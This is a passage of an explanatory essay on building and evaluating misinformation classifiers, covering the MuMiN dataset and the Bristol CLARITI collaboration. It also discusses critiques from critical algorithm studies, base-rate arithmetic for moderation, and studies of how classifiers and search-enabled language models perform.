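In *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification*, an earlier version of the group's paper, Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023) explain that the team built the dataset to include the variables in these hypotheses. The hypotheses therefore determined what data the team collected, before it trained any model.

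The first five hypotheses describe how people behave on average around a claim, not whether the claim is true. Suppose a mother accurately reports that her son had a temperature after a flu jab, and many of her followers share vaccine rumours. A model that relies on the third hypothesis would rate her post as more likely to be false, whatever it says, and would rate a false claim from somebody with respectable followers as more likely to be true. This may still improve the model's average score, because the people around a claim are real evidence about it. But the mother can't rebut that evidence by showing that her post is accurate.

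### Choosing inputs and outputs

The team took fact-checkers' verdicts from a Google search service and posts from Twitter. Both were easy to obtain, and other researchers already used them, which made comparison simpler. At the time, Twitter let academics download 10 million tweets a month, while Meta made its data harder to get. A model built from this data has no examples of misinformation from private Facebook groups, which may well look different.

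Nielsen and McConville's description of the procedure shows how each filter shaped the result. To find active fact-checkers, they searched Google's service for "coronavirus" and "covid" in dozens of languages, and arrived at 115 organisations. From these they collected 128,070 claims going back to each organisation's founding. They then looked for tweets from the three days up to the date of each claim and kept those with at least five retweets, which removed about 90% of them. Software then linked tweets to claims with a similar meaning. The largest version of the dataset, also called MuMiN, has 12,914 claims in 41 languages and more than 21 million tweets, including replies and other posts by the users involved.

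Only organisations that had covered the pandemic could get onto the list, and some of them lost far more claims than others. The final dataset kept 111 of Health Feedback's 328 claims, but only 31 of the 4,996 from the Indian fact-checker Alt News. The five-retweet rule was sensible, since the team wanted to catch stories that might go viral, but it also meant that the collection started from posts that had already attracted some interest.

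The linking step has the same weakness as the imaginary platform's matching tool, since a tweet can match a claim without endorsing it. In one of Nielsen and McConville's examples, the claim is that a nurse fainted after a Covid vaccination and then died, but the headline of the article paired with it says only that she fainted. For tweets, the model's task is to predict whether they *discuss* a claim that fact-checkers rated as misinformation, so a correction of the flu rumour would get the same label as the rumour itself.

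Nielsen and McConville acknowledge that some links are wrong, and they offer two smaller versions of the dataset with stricter matching. The stricter matching removes loose matches like the one about the nurse who fainted, but not corrections, which can match a rumour very closely.

### Turning verdicts into ground truth

Fact-checkers write their verdicts in their own words, from "Broadly correct" to "Three Pinocchios", but a classifier needs a fixed set of labels. Nielsen and McConville sorted 2,500 verdicts by hand into "factual", "misinformation" and "other", then trained a separate model to sort the rest. The main classifier's ground truth is therefore largely the output of another classifier. That classifier was very accurate on another 1,000 verdicts, with a macro F1 of 0.99 for the two main categories and 0.92 with "other" included.

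"Accurate" here means following the rules the two researchers had set. They counted "mostly true" as factual and "half true" as misinformation, reasoning that a statement with a significant false part is misleading. They dropped everything in "other", including verdicts such as "More complex than that".

Nielsen and McConville mention an earlier system by Kashyap Popat and colleagues that also counted "mostly true" as true but ignored claims that were only partly true. A fact-checker might reasonably call the post about the flu jab half true, because it distorts a real finding. Popat's rule would leave the post out, while MuMiN's would label it misinformation, like a claim that vaccines contain microchips. Both rules are defensible, and a high score can't show which is better, because each rule also determines the answers the model is scored against.

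The team also kept only claims on which the fact-checkers' verdicts were unanimous. This makes the labels cleaner by removing some of the cases that professionals themselves find hard. A platform can't remove those cases from its users' posts, so a test without them will probably flatter the model. The rule appears in the joint paper with the social scientists but not in Nielsen and McConville's own paper, so someone who read only the latter wouldn't know about it. (Unanimous verdicts can also change later, as some did about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.)

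About 95% of the claims in the ground truth are misinformation, because fact-checkers spend most of their time on claims that look false, and some publish nothing else. A common remedy is to add articles from trusted news outlets as examples of true content. The data scientists decided against this because a model could then score well by telling news articles from rumours, or new material from old, without learning what distinguishes true claims from false ones.

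That was a sound reason, but only about 670 factual claims remained in the largest version, spread over dozens of languages. In the medium-sized version, all 362 claims in Hindi are misinformation, as are all 115 in Indonesian and all 111 in Bengali. A model could therefore learn to treat Hindi itself as a sign of falsehood. The test set wouldn't expose the mistake, since it contains no true claims in Hindi either.

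### Validating the model

With data this lopsided, accuracy is misleading. In a set of 1,000 claims with roughly MuMiN's proportions, 950 would be misinformation and 50 would be factual. A program that labels everything misinformation would be right 95% of the time. Its precision on misinformation would be 0.95 and its recall 1, giving an F1 of about 0.97. But all 50 factual claims would be false positives, so its F1 for the factual category would be zero.

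Now imagine a second program that recognises 25 of the 50 factual claims, but also mistakes 50 of the false ones for fact.

| Measure | Calls everything misinformation | Recognises half of the factual claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 92.5% |
| F1 for misinformation | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| F1 for factual claims | 0 | 0.40 |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

Only the second program can tell the two kinds of claim apart, yet it has the lower accuracy. Nielsen and McConville therefore reported macro F1. Their best result for claims was 0.63, from a model that used only text, and their best for tweets was 0.61, from one that also used the network of users and posts around each tweet. Always answering "misinformation" scored about 0.48. The models did better than that, but not nearly well enough to act on people's posts without human supervision. On the largest version of the dataset, a model that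 used only the images in tweets did no better than always answering "misinformation". It did slightly better on the smaller versions, which weakly supports the hypothesis about images.

Even the 0.63 is uncertain, because it comes from the smallest version of the dataset. Based on the percentages in Nielsen and McConville's paper, that version's test set contains only about 13 factual claims. Half of the macro F1 depends on those 13, so getting a few of them right or wrong by chance would change the score noticeably.

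The data scientists also made the test harder. Most researchers divide their examples at random into a training set and a test set. Posts about the same event can then end up in both, and a model can do well by recognising the event. Nielsen and McConville put whole groups of related claims in one set or the other, because a useful tool has to deal with new events. When they tried a random split, the network model's score on tweets in the largest version rose from 0.61 to 0.80.

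This comparison is the project's best evidence that a contingency matters, because it measures the effect of one. The joint paper gives good reasons to expect that different choices on most of the other contingencies would have changed the results, but the group didn't rebuild the model to check. Nobody knows whether counting "half true" as factual would have moved the score by 0.1 or by 0.001, or whose posts it would have affected.

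In the group's discussions, the data scientists compared the field to the "wild west", because researchers have no agreed way of reporting progress. They may compare a model for medical rumours with one for election stories as if they had run both on the same test. The social scientists replied that such scores show who is ahead within the field but are little help in judging how useful a model would be to anyone else. A platform can still cite a high score as a reason to do without human moderators.

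### Anticipating deployment

The papers report no live use of the classifier, so at the fifth step the group had to anticipate problems. Like REPHRAIN's evaluators, the group distinguishes software that acts by itself from software whose flags people review. A platform may want high precision when nobody checks the results, but high recall when moderators can discard the mistakes.

Their other worries are about the companies. A platform may apply one policy across countries with different laws and politics, treat a low error rate as negligible, and leave it to the people it wrongly penalises to appeal. It also earns money from attention, which false stories attract. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that a tool for spotting bad posts can distract from the platform's own part in spreading them. These points rest on other people's research. The group had no platform to study, and its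 eight months with two data scientists in Bristol could neither confirm nor refute them.

### The recommendations and what changed

Nielsen and McConville accepted that the social and ethical problems were real, but thought they were outside the scope of a short technical project. They also expected larger, better-balanced datasets to make up for some of the model's limitations. The social scientists held that more data could not solve the problems they had raised.

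Both sides were right, but about different contingencies. More data could fix the problem with Hindi, if somebody found enough true claims in Hindi, but not the problem with "half true", because the half-true claims in a larger dataset would still be labelled by the same rule.

The group nevertheless agreed on three recommendations. Developers should be reflexive about more than their data, and publish a report with each model that explains how they defined the problem, what choices they made, who employs them and who funded the work. Domínguez Hernández and Owen would also include the researchers' values and political stances. This information is the hardest to use, because a reader who learns that a developer votes Green still doesn't know which labels that affected, if any. A sentence saying that "half true" counts as misinformation is immediately useful.

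Developers should also evaluate models for particular places, languages and subjects, and re-evaluate them when circumstances change. If a fact-checker revises a verdict or a user deletes a post, the dataset and the published score should change too. The group also suggests testing models against labels from different fact-checkers, to see whether the fact-checkers' politics or choice of claims affects the outcome. This experiment would be fairly easy to run and could show how much some of the contingencies matter.

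The last recommendation is to measure uncertainty and publish it alongside the scores. Some of the uncertainty comes from gaps in the data and simplified labels, and some comes from chance. Twitter gave researchers only a sample of posts, so two people who ran the same search could get different datasets. Fully documenting how the data was collected would at least let others see where this had happened.

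The papers identify one practical change. The data scientists put their collection software on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can inspect the decisions built into it. It isn't clear how much credit the collaboration deserves for this. The dataset went public on 24 February 2022, according to McConville, Nielsen and Rigby's (2022) catalogue entry for *MuMiN*, and the joint paper came out in July 2023. Nielsen and McConville already announce the code's release in their own paper, and they give a technical reason for it: misinformation changes quickly, and other researchers need to be able to extend the data.

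Domínguez Hernández and Owen report that the first technical publications kept to their original schedule and made no explicit reference to the collaboration, and that the project could acknowledge some of the findings only in retrospect. The papers don't report that the team changed a label, a filter or a test because of the discussions. The group also says that its findings reflect the concerns of one team on one project, along with a limited selection of other research. CLARITI is good evidence that these choices exist and that outsiders can learn to find them, but it doesn't show that finding them leads to a better classifier.

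### Do sociologists see more clearly than engineers?

Michael Lynch, a sociologist of science, objected to this kind of exercise long before CLARITI. In *Against Reflexivity as an Academic Virtue and Source of Privileged Knowledge* (2000), he warned that social scientists may treat reflexivity as "a source of superior insight" that the supposedly unreflective people they study lack. If he is right, a sociologist who tells an engineer to examine her assumptions is mostly claiming higher status than hers.

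Domínguez Hernández and Owen take the objection seriously, and reply that everyone in their project had to examine their own position, a practice they call collective self-critique. At one point a data scientist remarked, "We have opened a can of worms, what do we do about this?" The group then discussed the critics' responsibilities, asking whether listing a tool's flaws does any good by itself, whether people who criticise a solution should share responsibility for finding a better one, and whether the sociologists' presence might merely make the tool look respectable.

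The reply is only partly convincing. The social scientists proposed the collaboration, designed the study, led the discussions and wrote the first drafts, and they admit that they risked imposing their own account on their colleagues. The papers also examine each choice made in building the model but don't do the same for the ethnography, although another pair of sociologists would surely have asked different questions.

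The technical paper also gives Lynch some support. Before the critique appeared, Nielsen and McConville had disclosed the "half true" rule, explained why they left the data unbalanced, split the data by event, and warned that some of the fact-checkers' verdicts might be contentious or wrong. Domínguez Hernández and Owen acknowledge that the data scientists had already recognised and dealt with some of the main contingencies. The social scientists contributed more on what might happen after deployment, the interests of platforms, and how much developers should disclose.

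Both professions missed a problem with the data. Figures in Nielsen and McConville's paper show that every Hindi claim in the medium-sized dataset is misinformation, but neither that paper nor the joint papers comment on this. A fact-checker from Alt News might have spotted the problem quickly, but the group was made up of four researchers from one British university.

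## What does critical algorithm studies look for beyond the model itself?

The Bristol group mostly examined choices inside one model. If a platform had adopted the classifier, much of what happened to a post would have depended on people the group never met, such as the users who report posts, the contractors who review them and the managers who decide what to do about flagged posts. Scholars in critical algorithm studies count those people as part of the system.

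### People, rules and code

The founding texts of critical algorithm studies argue that the programmer's definition of an algorithm, a series of steps that turns an input into an output, leaves out most of what matters about a search engine or a news feed. In *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014), the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie examined why people trust such systems to decide what is worth knowing. In *Knowing Algorithms* (2013), the anthropologist Nick Seaver complained that computer scientists study whether an algorithm is efficient but not how it is used or what effects it has.

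In *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, the geographer Rob Kitchin (2014) gives an example from his own work. He and his colleagues wanted to use a national property database to count Ireland's ghost estates, the many housing developments left unfinished or empty after the 2008 crash. Before a computer could count them, the researchers had to decide how many houses make an estate and how many of those must be empty. They settled on at least ten houses, with more than half vacant or under construction. This rule excludes a row of nine derelict houses, but a programmer checking the code would find no error.

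Nielsen and McConville's rule that "half true" counts as misinformation works the same way. Drawing on Gillespie, Kitchin concludes that algorithms are objective, impartial and reliable only as "carefully crafted fictions". That goes too far, at least for reliability. A program that gives the same post the same label every time is more consistent than a tired moderator, and anyone with access can check that, although consistency doesn't make the rule a good one.

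Gillespie (2018), in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, describes the people who do moderation work alongside the software. In 2009, 150 of Facebook's 850 employees moderated content, but large platforms now pass most of the first round of review to contractors. Suppose a nurse reports the post about the flu jab because it will frighten her elderly patients. The form records her worry only as a category chosen from a menu. A contractor then sees the post for a few seconds, usually without the conversation around it, and follows instructions that a policy team has condensed from the public rules. Each handover changes the meaning a little, so what users take for hypocrisy may be a difference between what the people who wrote a rule meant and how others apply it. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025), from a research institute in Berlin, adds that many reviewers work in precarious conditions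 in countries such as the Philippines and Kenya, while the guidelines and algorithms come largely from the Global North.

### Political choices that look technical

Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020), in *Algorithmic content moderation*, worry about moderation software both when it fails and when it works. They distinguish classifiers from matching software, which here compares an upload's digital fingerprint with a list of known items. The fingerprint survives small changes such as a watermark. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, people tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours. The company automatically blocked about 1.2 million attempts, which few people would object to.

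Other categories are more contentious. Facebook has boasted of proactively removing 99.6% of terrorist propaganda, but it reported figures only for content related to ISIS and al-Qaeda. This left out the political question of whether a Kurdish or Kashmiri separatist group is a terrorist organisation. Likewise, if a platform announced that it had removed 99% of vaccine misinformation, the public would learn how efficiently it enforced its list of false claims but not who had compiled the list.

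Gorwa and colleagues call this de-politicisation and compare it with spam filtering. It can be hard to decide whether an email is unsolicited, but filters now sort email out of sight and hardly anyone asks how. Spam filtering can reasonably be called a success, and not every decision needs a public debate. Skipping the debate is reasonable where most people agree about the category, as they do about spam, but people disagree about whether a post that distorts a real study should lose its audience.

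These arguments predate the use of LLMs in moderation, but they still apply. An LLM can follow a written policy and explain its decision fluently, which may make a contested rule look even more like a neutral finding. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* reports that Meta has started using LLMs to provide a second opinion on some content before it acts, and warns that these models can also amplify social biases.

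### Scale as a reason to automate

Platforms usually reply that they have no alternative to automation. In 2014 Del Harvey, who ran trust and safety at Twitter, pointed out that even if 99.999% of tweets posed no risk, about 150,000 a month would remain. Gillespie argues in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020) that the size of platforms makes AI seem inevitable, but that it isn't clear they should automate moderation even if they could do it effectively. Platforms are also this large partly because they chose to grow, which has been profitable.

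Scale also makes good test results misleading. Gillespie cites a leading nudity detector that caught 94% of nude images and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Suppose a misinformation tool did equally well. On a test set in which half of the posts are misinformation, its precision (the share of flagged posts that are misinformation) would be about 95%. If only one post in 100 on the platform were misinformation, then in a million posts the tool would catch 9,400 of the 10,000 misinformation posts and wrongly flag 49,500 others. Its precision would fall to 16%.

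Dave Willner, who once ran content policy at Facebook, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a talk on moderating with AI that people are bad at moderation and a weaker option than AI. He says that agreeing on values may be easier than sorting posts by them. For example, everyone at a company may agree that photographs of breastfeeding should stay up, and its moderators will still remove some of them. He may well be right about the photographs, but two people who both want dangerous health falsehoods removed can still disagree about whether a particular post about flu is one, and more accurate sorting wouldn't settle that.

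### The limits of transparency

In *Seeing without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) give ten reasons why publishing the hidden choices in an algorithm may not be enough, and several apply to a tool that demotes posts. Publishing the code could help people who want to evade the tool. A platform could release so much material that nobody finds the important part. If engineers retrain the model every week, it will have changed by the time an outsider understands it. A user who learns why the tool demoted her post may still have no power to change the decision. The sociologist Angèle Christin credits Ananny and Crawford with arguing that researchers should stop treating algorithms as bounded objects that somebody only has to open.

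Gorwa and colleagues agree that transparency is not a complete solution, but they call minimum transparency standards essential because without them neither users nor experts can see patterns in a platform's decisions.

Secrecy also makes the critics' own claims about how these systems work hard to verify. Gorwa and colleagues relied on press releases, technical papers and journalism, and they admit that they have almost certainly missed some systems. They read a Facebook statement about adding text to a shared terrorism database as suggesting that the company was checking every ordinary status update against it, which may be right, but they couldn't confirm it.

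Critics can often test what a system does without seeing inside it. When Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, released Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, people found that it rated the single word "Arabs" 63% toxic and "I love führer" only 3%. Other criticisms can rely on public information, such as Facebook's own reports, which showed which terrorist groups it counted. Insiders may not see the whole system either. According to Social Science Space (2018), Seaver found that coders at technology companies felt alienated from their projects, partly because each often worked on one small piece. Still, two strange scores don't show how often a tool goes wrong or why, and researchers need the company's data to find out.

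### Five abstraction errors

Engineers cope with complexity by abstraction: they treat part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore the rest. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues (2019), describes five "traps" that people trying to make machine learning fair fall into when the part they ignore is the society around the software. The moderation examples below are hypothetical.

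| Error | What the builders overlook | Example in moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The people and institutions that turn an output into a result | A tool's flags are equally accurate in English and Spanish, but the platform has few Spanish-speaking reviewers, so wrong flags in Spanish stand for weeks |
| Portability | Differences between the setting a tool came from and its new one | A model trained on American election claims judges rumours about a cholera outbreak in Zambia |
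| Formalism | The parts of a social idea that no formula captures | A platform equalises false positive rates across political parties and calls the tool fair, but gives nobody a way to appeal |
| Ripple effect | Changes in behaviour that the tool itself causes | Once some posts carry warnings, readers start to assume that the others are true |
| Solutionism | The possibility that the best answer isn't technical | Parents swap vaccine rumours because nobody at the local clinic answers the phone |

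Every model leaves something out, so a critic has to show that the omission matters. The models in research on misinformation tools surprisingly often leave out the user.

### Tools without users

In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) examined how researchers in automated fact-checking describe the purpose of their work. All three are computer scientists, so this is criticism from inside the field. They took the 100 most cited papers from a public list and extracted the sentences, mostly from the introductions, about what each paper did and why. They then labelled the goal, the technique, how it would be applied, whose claims the tool would analyse, who would use its output and who owned the model. From these labels, they identified one or more accounts in each paper of how the work would be used.

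Two of them did the coding in two rounds and settled the list of labels after the first. Their agreement on the stories was 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Of the 100 papers reviewed, 82 presented their work as a way to limit misinformation, but 56% were vague about how it would do so. In 31%, a tool would identify misinformation, but the paper didn't explain what would happen next. In 19%, the only stated use was opposing misinformation, and 14% proposed debunking without making clear whether the software would replace fact-checkers or help them. These categories overlap. Among the clear proposals, 22% of papers proposed automating fact-checking completely, 18% proposed helping people write fact-checks, and only 4% described automated moderation.

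Even among the clear stories, only 51% named an intended user, and no more than 7.1% did in any of the three vague kinds. Human content moderators didn't appear as users in any of the 100 papers.

The techniques often didn't suit the stated purpose either. Of the papers that aimed to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and only 31% included a search for evidence, although a good fact-check consists mostly of finding and explaining evidence. Half of the stories about automated moderation proposed removing posts automatically. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite research suggesting that removal can spread the same message on other platforms. Only 18% of the clear stories, and none of the vague ones, cited earlier work as evidence that the plan would succeed. Some of those citations were weak. One paper cited as evidence that full automation is effective had only suggested that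 the task might be relevant.

The coders counted only explicit statements, mostly in introductions, so they may have missed uses that some researchers explained later in the paper. A vague introduction also doesn't prove that a tool is useless. But a team that hasn't decided whether its tool is for journalists or moderators can't ask either group what they need, and has no good basis for choosing between precision and recall.

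In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) used software built around Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to automate the same coding for 102 papers from 2023 and 2024. The share proposing full automation was 7.8%, compared with 22% in the earlier set. The share aiming to help people write fact-checks rose from 18% to 27.5%, and the share aiming to generate written justifications rose from 9% to 21.6%. But vague accounts of debunking also became more common.

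These trends are less certain than they look. When the software labelled a paper vague, it was right about 76% of the time, and it sometimes put papers in the vague-debunking category by mistake, which could explain part of that rise. On the test papers, only 35% of the labels assigned by either the software or the human coders were assigned by both. People coded the first set and software coded the second, so some of the change may come from the switch in coder. The first set also consisted of the most cited papers. The move away from full automation is large enough to be plausible, but 7.8% is a rough estimate.

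### Who is harmed at each step

Neumann and colleagues start from the people a tool affects. They build on the information scholar Kay Mathiesen's idea of informational justice and distinguish four kinds. Participatory justice is a fair chance to speak and be heard, and recognitional justice is fair and accurate portrayal. Distributive justice concerns who gets good information and who bears the burdens of moderation. Epistemic justice means giving people due credit as sources of knowledge. An error can violate different kinds of justice for different people, depending on the stage at which it occurs.

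| Stage | What can go wrong | Who is harmed | What an auditor could compare between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims to check | The tool passes over rumours that circulate mainly in one community | Members who need good information (distributive); people whom the rumours misrepresent (recognitional); users whose reports the tool ignores (epistemic) | False negative rates |
| Finding evidence | The tool searches only "trusted" sources that rarely cover the community, or ranks popular pages above relevant ones | Readers who get poorer checks (distributive); reliable local sources that the tool overlooks (epistemic); people about whom it retrieves falsehoods as evidence (recognitional) | Precision and recall of the evidence |
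| Reaching a verdict | The tool clears a false claim | Readers who believe it (distributive); people whose reputation it damages (recognitional) | False negative rates |
| Reaching a verdict | The tool flags a legitimate post | The person who posted it (participatory); readers who lose access to it (distributive) | False positive rates |

The first stage is the easiest to overlook, because nobody sees the claims a tool never selects. Snopes, an American fact-checking site, has said it writes about whatever the greatest number of readers are asking about. This seemingly neutral rule will rarely pick up a rumour aimed at a small immigrant community, because too few readers will ask about it. The second stage reflects the uneven spread of fact-checking around the world. In the count Neumann and colleagues use, North America had about 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people and Asia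 had 19.

Errors at successive stages can also compound. Suppose a tool correctly handles 80% of false claims in English and 60% in Spanish at each of the three stages. If the errors are independent, it catches 51% of the English claims overall but only 22% of the Spanish ones. An audit of any one stage would show a much smaller gap.

Neumann and colleagues set out where to look for these harms, but didn't measure any of them in a working system. They acknowledge that comparing error rates between groups is difficult in practice, because an auditor must know who belongs to which group. Guessing people's gender from their posts, for example, can itself harm transgender users.

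### What the category leaves out

All these error rates rest on the assumption that the tool is looking for the right thing. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) tested that assumption in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* by comparing false stories flagged by fact-checkers with unflagged stories that nevertheless cast doubt on Covid vaccines.

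The researchers first ran two experiments, with 18,725 participants in all, to measure how vaccine headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Reading one piece of vaccine misinformation lowered that intention by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect depended most on how strongly a headline implied that the vaccine was harmful. Once the researchers accounted for this, whether the headline was true made little difference.

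They then used a machine-learning model and ratings from ordinary people to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that Americans had shared on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. Finally, they combined each prediction with the number of times people had seen the link to estimate the total effect on about 233 million American users.

Flagged misinformation received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. The researchers estimated that it lowered the average user's intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points, while unflagged sceptical content lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Flagged stories did more damage per view, but unflagged ones reached far more people. The most viewed unflagged story, a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had nearly 55 million views, over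 six times as many as all the flagged stories together. The death was real and officials were investigating it, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed him.

The figure of 46 depends on a chain of estimates. The experiments measured intentions rather than vaccinations, and a headline in a survey may affect people differently from one in a busy feed. The data covered only links, so it left out photographs, videos and comments, where there may have been many more falsehoods. The study also doesn't show that fact-checking was pointless, since Facebook's demotions are probably one reason so few people saw the flagged stories. Even so, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 40 for flagged links to have done as much harm as unflagged ones.

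This is a serious problem for judging a tool by its F1 score. The Tribune headline was misleading, but a classifier trained on flagged stories would learn not to flag the article, and that would count as correct on the test. A higher score could therefore leave most of the effect on vaccination unchanged.

Platforms can't simply widen the category, though. Newspapers have to be able to report a death that officials are investigating. A platform that demoted accurate stories because they put people off vaccines would be judging them by their effect on behaviour, which is much harder to defend than demoting a falsehood. (The sociologist Noortje Marres objects even to the confidence with which fact-checking tools separate facts from falsehoods.)

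### What should engineers build instead?

Engineers might reasonably ask how to act on these criticisms. David Moats and Nick Seaver's *"You Social Scientists Love Mind Games"* (2019) takes up this problem, starting from the difficulty of getting critics' insights into the practice of data science. The Data Ethics Club (2022), a discussion group, summed up the article, "very simplistically", as about why lessons from critical algorithm studies don't lead data scientists to act.

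In an experiment, Moats and Seaver asked data scientists to analyse a collection of critical writing about data science with the field's own tools, such as topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They hoped to start a discussion of both the criticism and the limits of the tools. The reactions showed how differently the two sides understood the exercise. Moats and Seaver concluded that people in both fields hold unexamined assumptions about how the fields should relate to each other, and that researchers should study these tensions instead of smoothing them over. This recommendation is sensible, but it won't help engineers who have to release a tool soon.

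One reply is that critics don't owe anyone a replacement. If the clinic's telephone is the problem, they should advise against building the classifier. Another reply is that some critics do give practical advice. Selbst and colleagues turn the five errors they identify into questions to ask before building anything, starting with whether technology suits the situation. Schlichtkrull and colleagues want researchers to name the intended users, explain how those users would use the tool, consider people other than journalists, match the technique to the goal and test whether it works.

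Other critics have worked alongside practitioners, as the Bristol sociologists did. Kozlowska (2021) summarises a study in which Gina Neff and colleagues observed academic data science teams, found them dealing with many of the critics' concerns in their daily work, and urged critics and data scientists to collaborate. Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek (2023), in *Ethical scaling for content moderation*, based their criticism of automated moderation on a collaborative project to label hateful posts, so they had experienced the ambiguities of labelling themselves.

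Most of this advice is about planning, describing and measuring a tool rather than what the tool should do. The Facebook study suggests designing software to look for widely read stories that are likely to mislead, even if they contain no false claim, and to help fact-checkers add the missing context. For the Tribune article, that context might be the number of people who would die in any two weeks without a vaccine. The platform wouldn't have to call the article false or hide it, but somebody would still have to choose which true stories need a note.

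## Does a high test score predict good results in use?

Scholars in all three fields argue that a good benchmark score is a poor predictor of how useful a tool will be. Other researchers have tested versions of that claim, first on trained classifiers and later on chatbots that search the web. Part of the argument for it can be made with arithmetic alone.

### One tool at two base rates

A misinformation detector's precision falls when the base rate, the share of posts that are misinformation, is much lower on a platform than in the test set. The error rates of the nudity detector in Gillespie's article showed the same effect. A misinformation tool might find 90% of the misinformation and wrongly flag 5% of everything else. If 1% of a million posts were misinformation, it would correctly flag 9,000 posts and wrongly flag 49,500, so only about 15% of its flags would be right. If the platform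 demoted every flagged post, more than five legitimate posts would lose readers for each piece of misinformation that did.

If a person reviews each flag before the platform acts, and each review takes a minute, the 58,500 flags take 975 hours, or a day's work for about 120 people. Reading all million posts in a day would take more than 2,000 people. If the reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and reject 90% of the incorrect ones, the platform demotes 8,100 pieces of misinformation and 4,950 legitimate posts. The reviewers reject 900 correct flags and never see the 1,000 false posts that the tool missed.

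| Use of the tool | Share of misinformation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 95% | 90% | 0.92 |
| Live posts, software acts alone | 1% | 15% | 90% | 0.26 |
| Live posts, a person reviews each flag | 1% | 62% | 81% | 0.70 |

So a tool that would do serious damage if used alone can still be useful to human reviewers. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's. The benefit shrinks if both misjudge the same distorted study, or if tired reviewers accept whatever the software flags. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements raises accuracy. That is a reason to mix some unflagged posts into the reviewers' queue without telling them which posts the software flagged.

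The base rate also depends on who picks the posts. Grok's clear verdicts in Wack and Warren's data divided almost evenly between true and false, so a balanced test set has roughly the right proportions for a chatbot that only answers users' requests. But an accurate post that somebody doubts is probably harder to judge than one that nobody questions, so the 5% error rate might not hold.

### Trained classifiers and unfamiliar news

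The arithmetic holds only if a tool performs as well on the platform as it did in the test, and trained classifiers often have not. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 248 papers on detecting misinformation. About 70% of those that gave performance figures claimed more than 80% accuracy on at least one task. Fewer than 5% of the methods had been tested in real time, and the few teams that ran such tests reported steep drops in performance. Two of those teams had built classifiers for misinformation websites, and most real-world websites carry no news.

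According to Xiao and Mayer, this is because very few of these methods checked any facts. The rest relied on signs that tend to accompany falsehood, such as an article's style or the way it spreads. To demonstrate this, they reran a neural network that another team had published in 2021. It correctly classified 99.5% of the articles in a collection of 45,000, where every true article came from Reuters, but only 52% of 804 articles about the Syrian war.

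They then took 100 recent articles from Reuters and 100 from the New York Times and falsified half of each set by swapping names, negating verbs and changing statistics, while keeping each newspaper's tone. The network's accuracy on these mixed sets was about 50%, no better than chance. It had apparently learned to recognise house style, which anyone can imitate.

None of the 248 papers set out to detect insinuation or leading questions either. The flu post ends with a leading question, "Why is nobody talking about this?"

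In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) measured the problem more systematically. They retrained a small language model on news articles from 2017 to 2022, each labelled reliable or unreliable according to its publisher's record. They held back particular years, topics or publishers from training and tested the model on those. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect classification, and which depends less than F1 on how common each category is.

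| What the model had not seen in training | Score on familiar material | Score on unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| An event (the Covid pandemic) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Certain topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Certain publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Scores were mediocre on data similar to the training data, and most were worse on unfamiliar data. Differences in political leaning had the largest effect. A model trained on centrist and left-leaning publishers could barely tell reliable from unreliable publishers on the right, which would be a serious problem for a platform already accused of bias.

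Surprisingly, the pandemic did not lower the scores in the table, even though it brought a new subject and new vocabulary. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about Covid much as they wrote about other subjects. Time was also less of a problem than it appears from the overall figure. A model trained on articles from 2020 scored 0.47 on that year and 0.45 on 2022. Much of the overall drop came from the 2017 articles, and probably reflects changes in which publishers the collection covered.

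The engineers' usual remedy, more varied data, also helped. When the researchers kept only the most prolific publisher in each category, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5. This supports the Bristol data scientists, who expected better datasets to fix some of their model's limitations. (The labels belong to publishers, though, so an accurate article in an unreliable newspaper counts as unreliable. The scores measure how well a model recognises bad outlets, and only indirectly how well it recognises false claims.)

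### Language models that can look things up

A classifier of this kind is given only the text it has to judge, whereas a language model with web search can, in principle, find the facts.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran the test with PolitiFact's six-point ratings that Stanford's article describes. The 15 models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between conditions is still informative. Standard models without search had a macro F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search and hardly ever cited a page. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score was 0.90.

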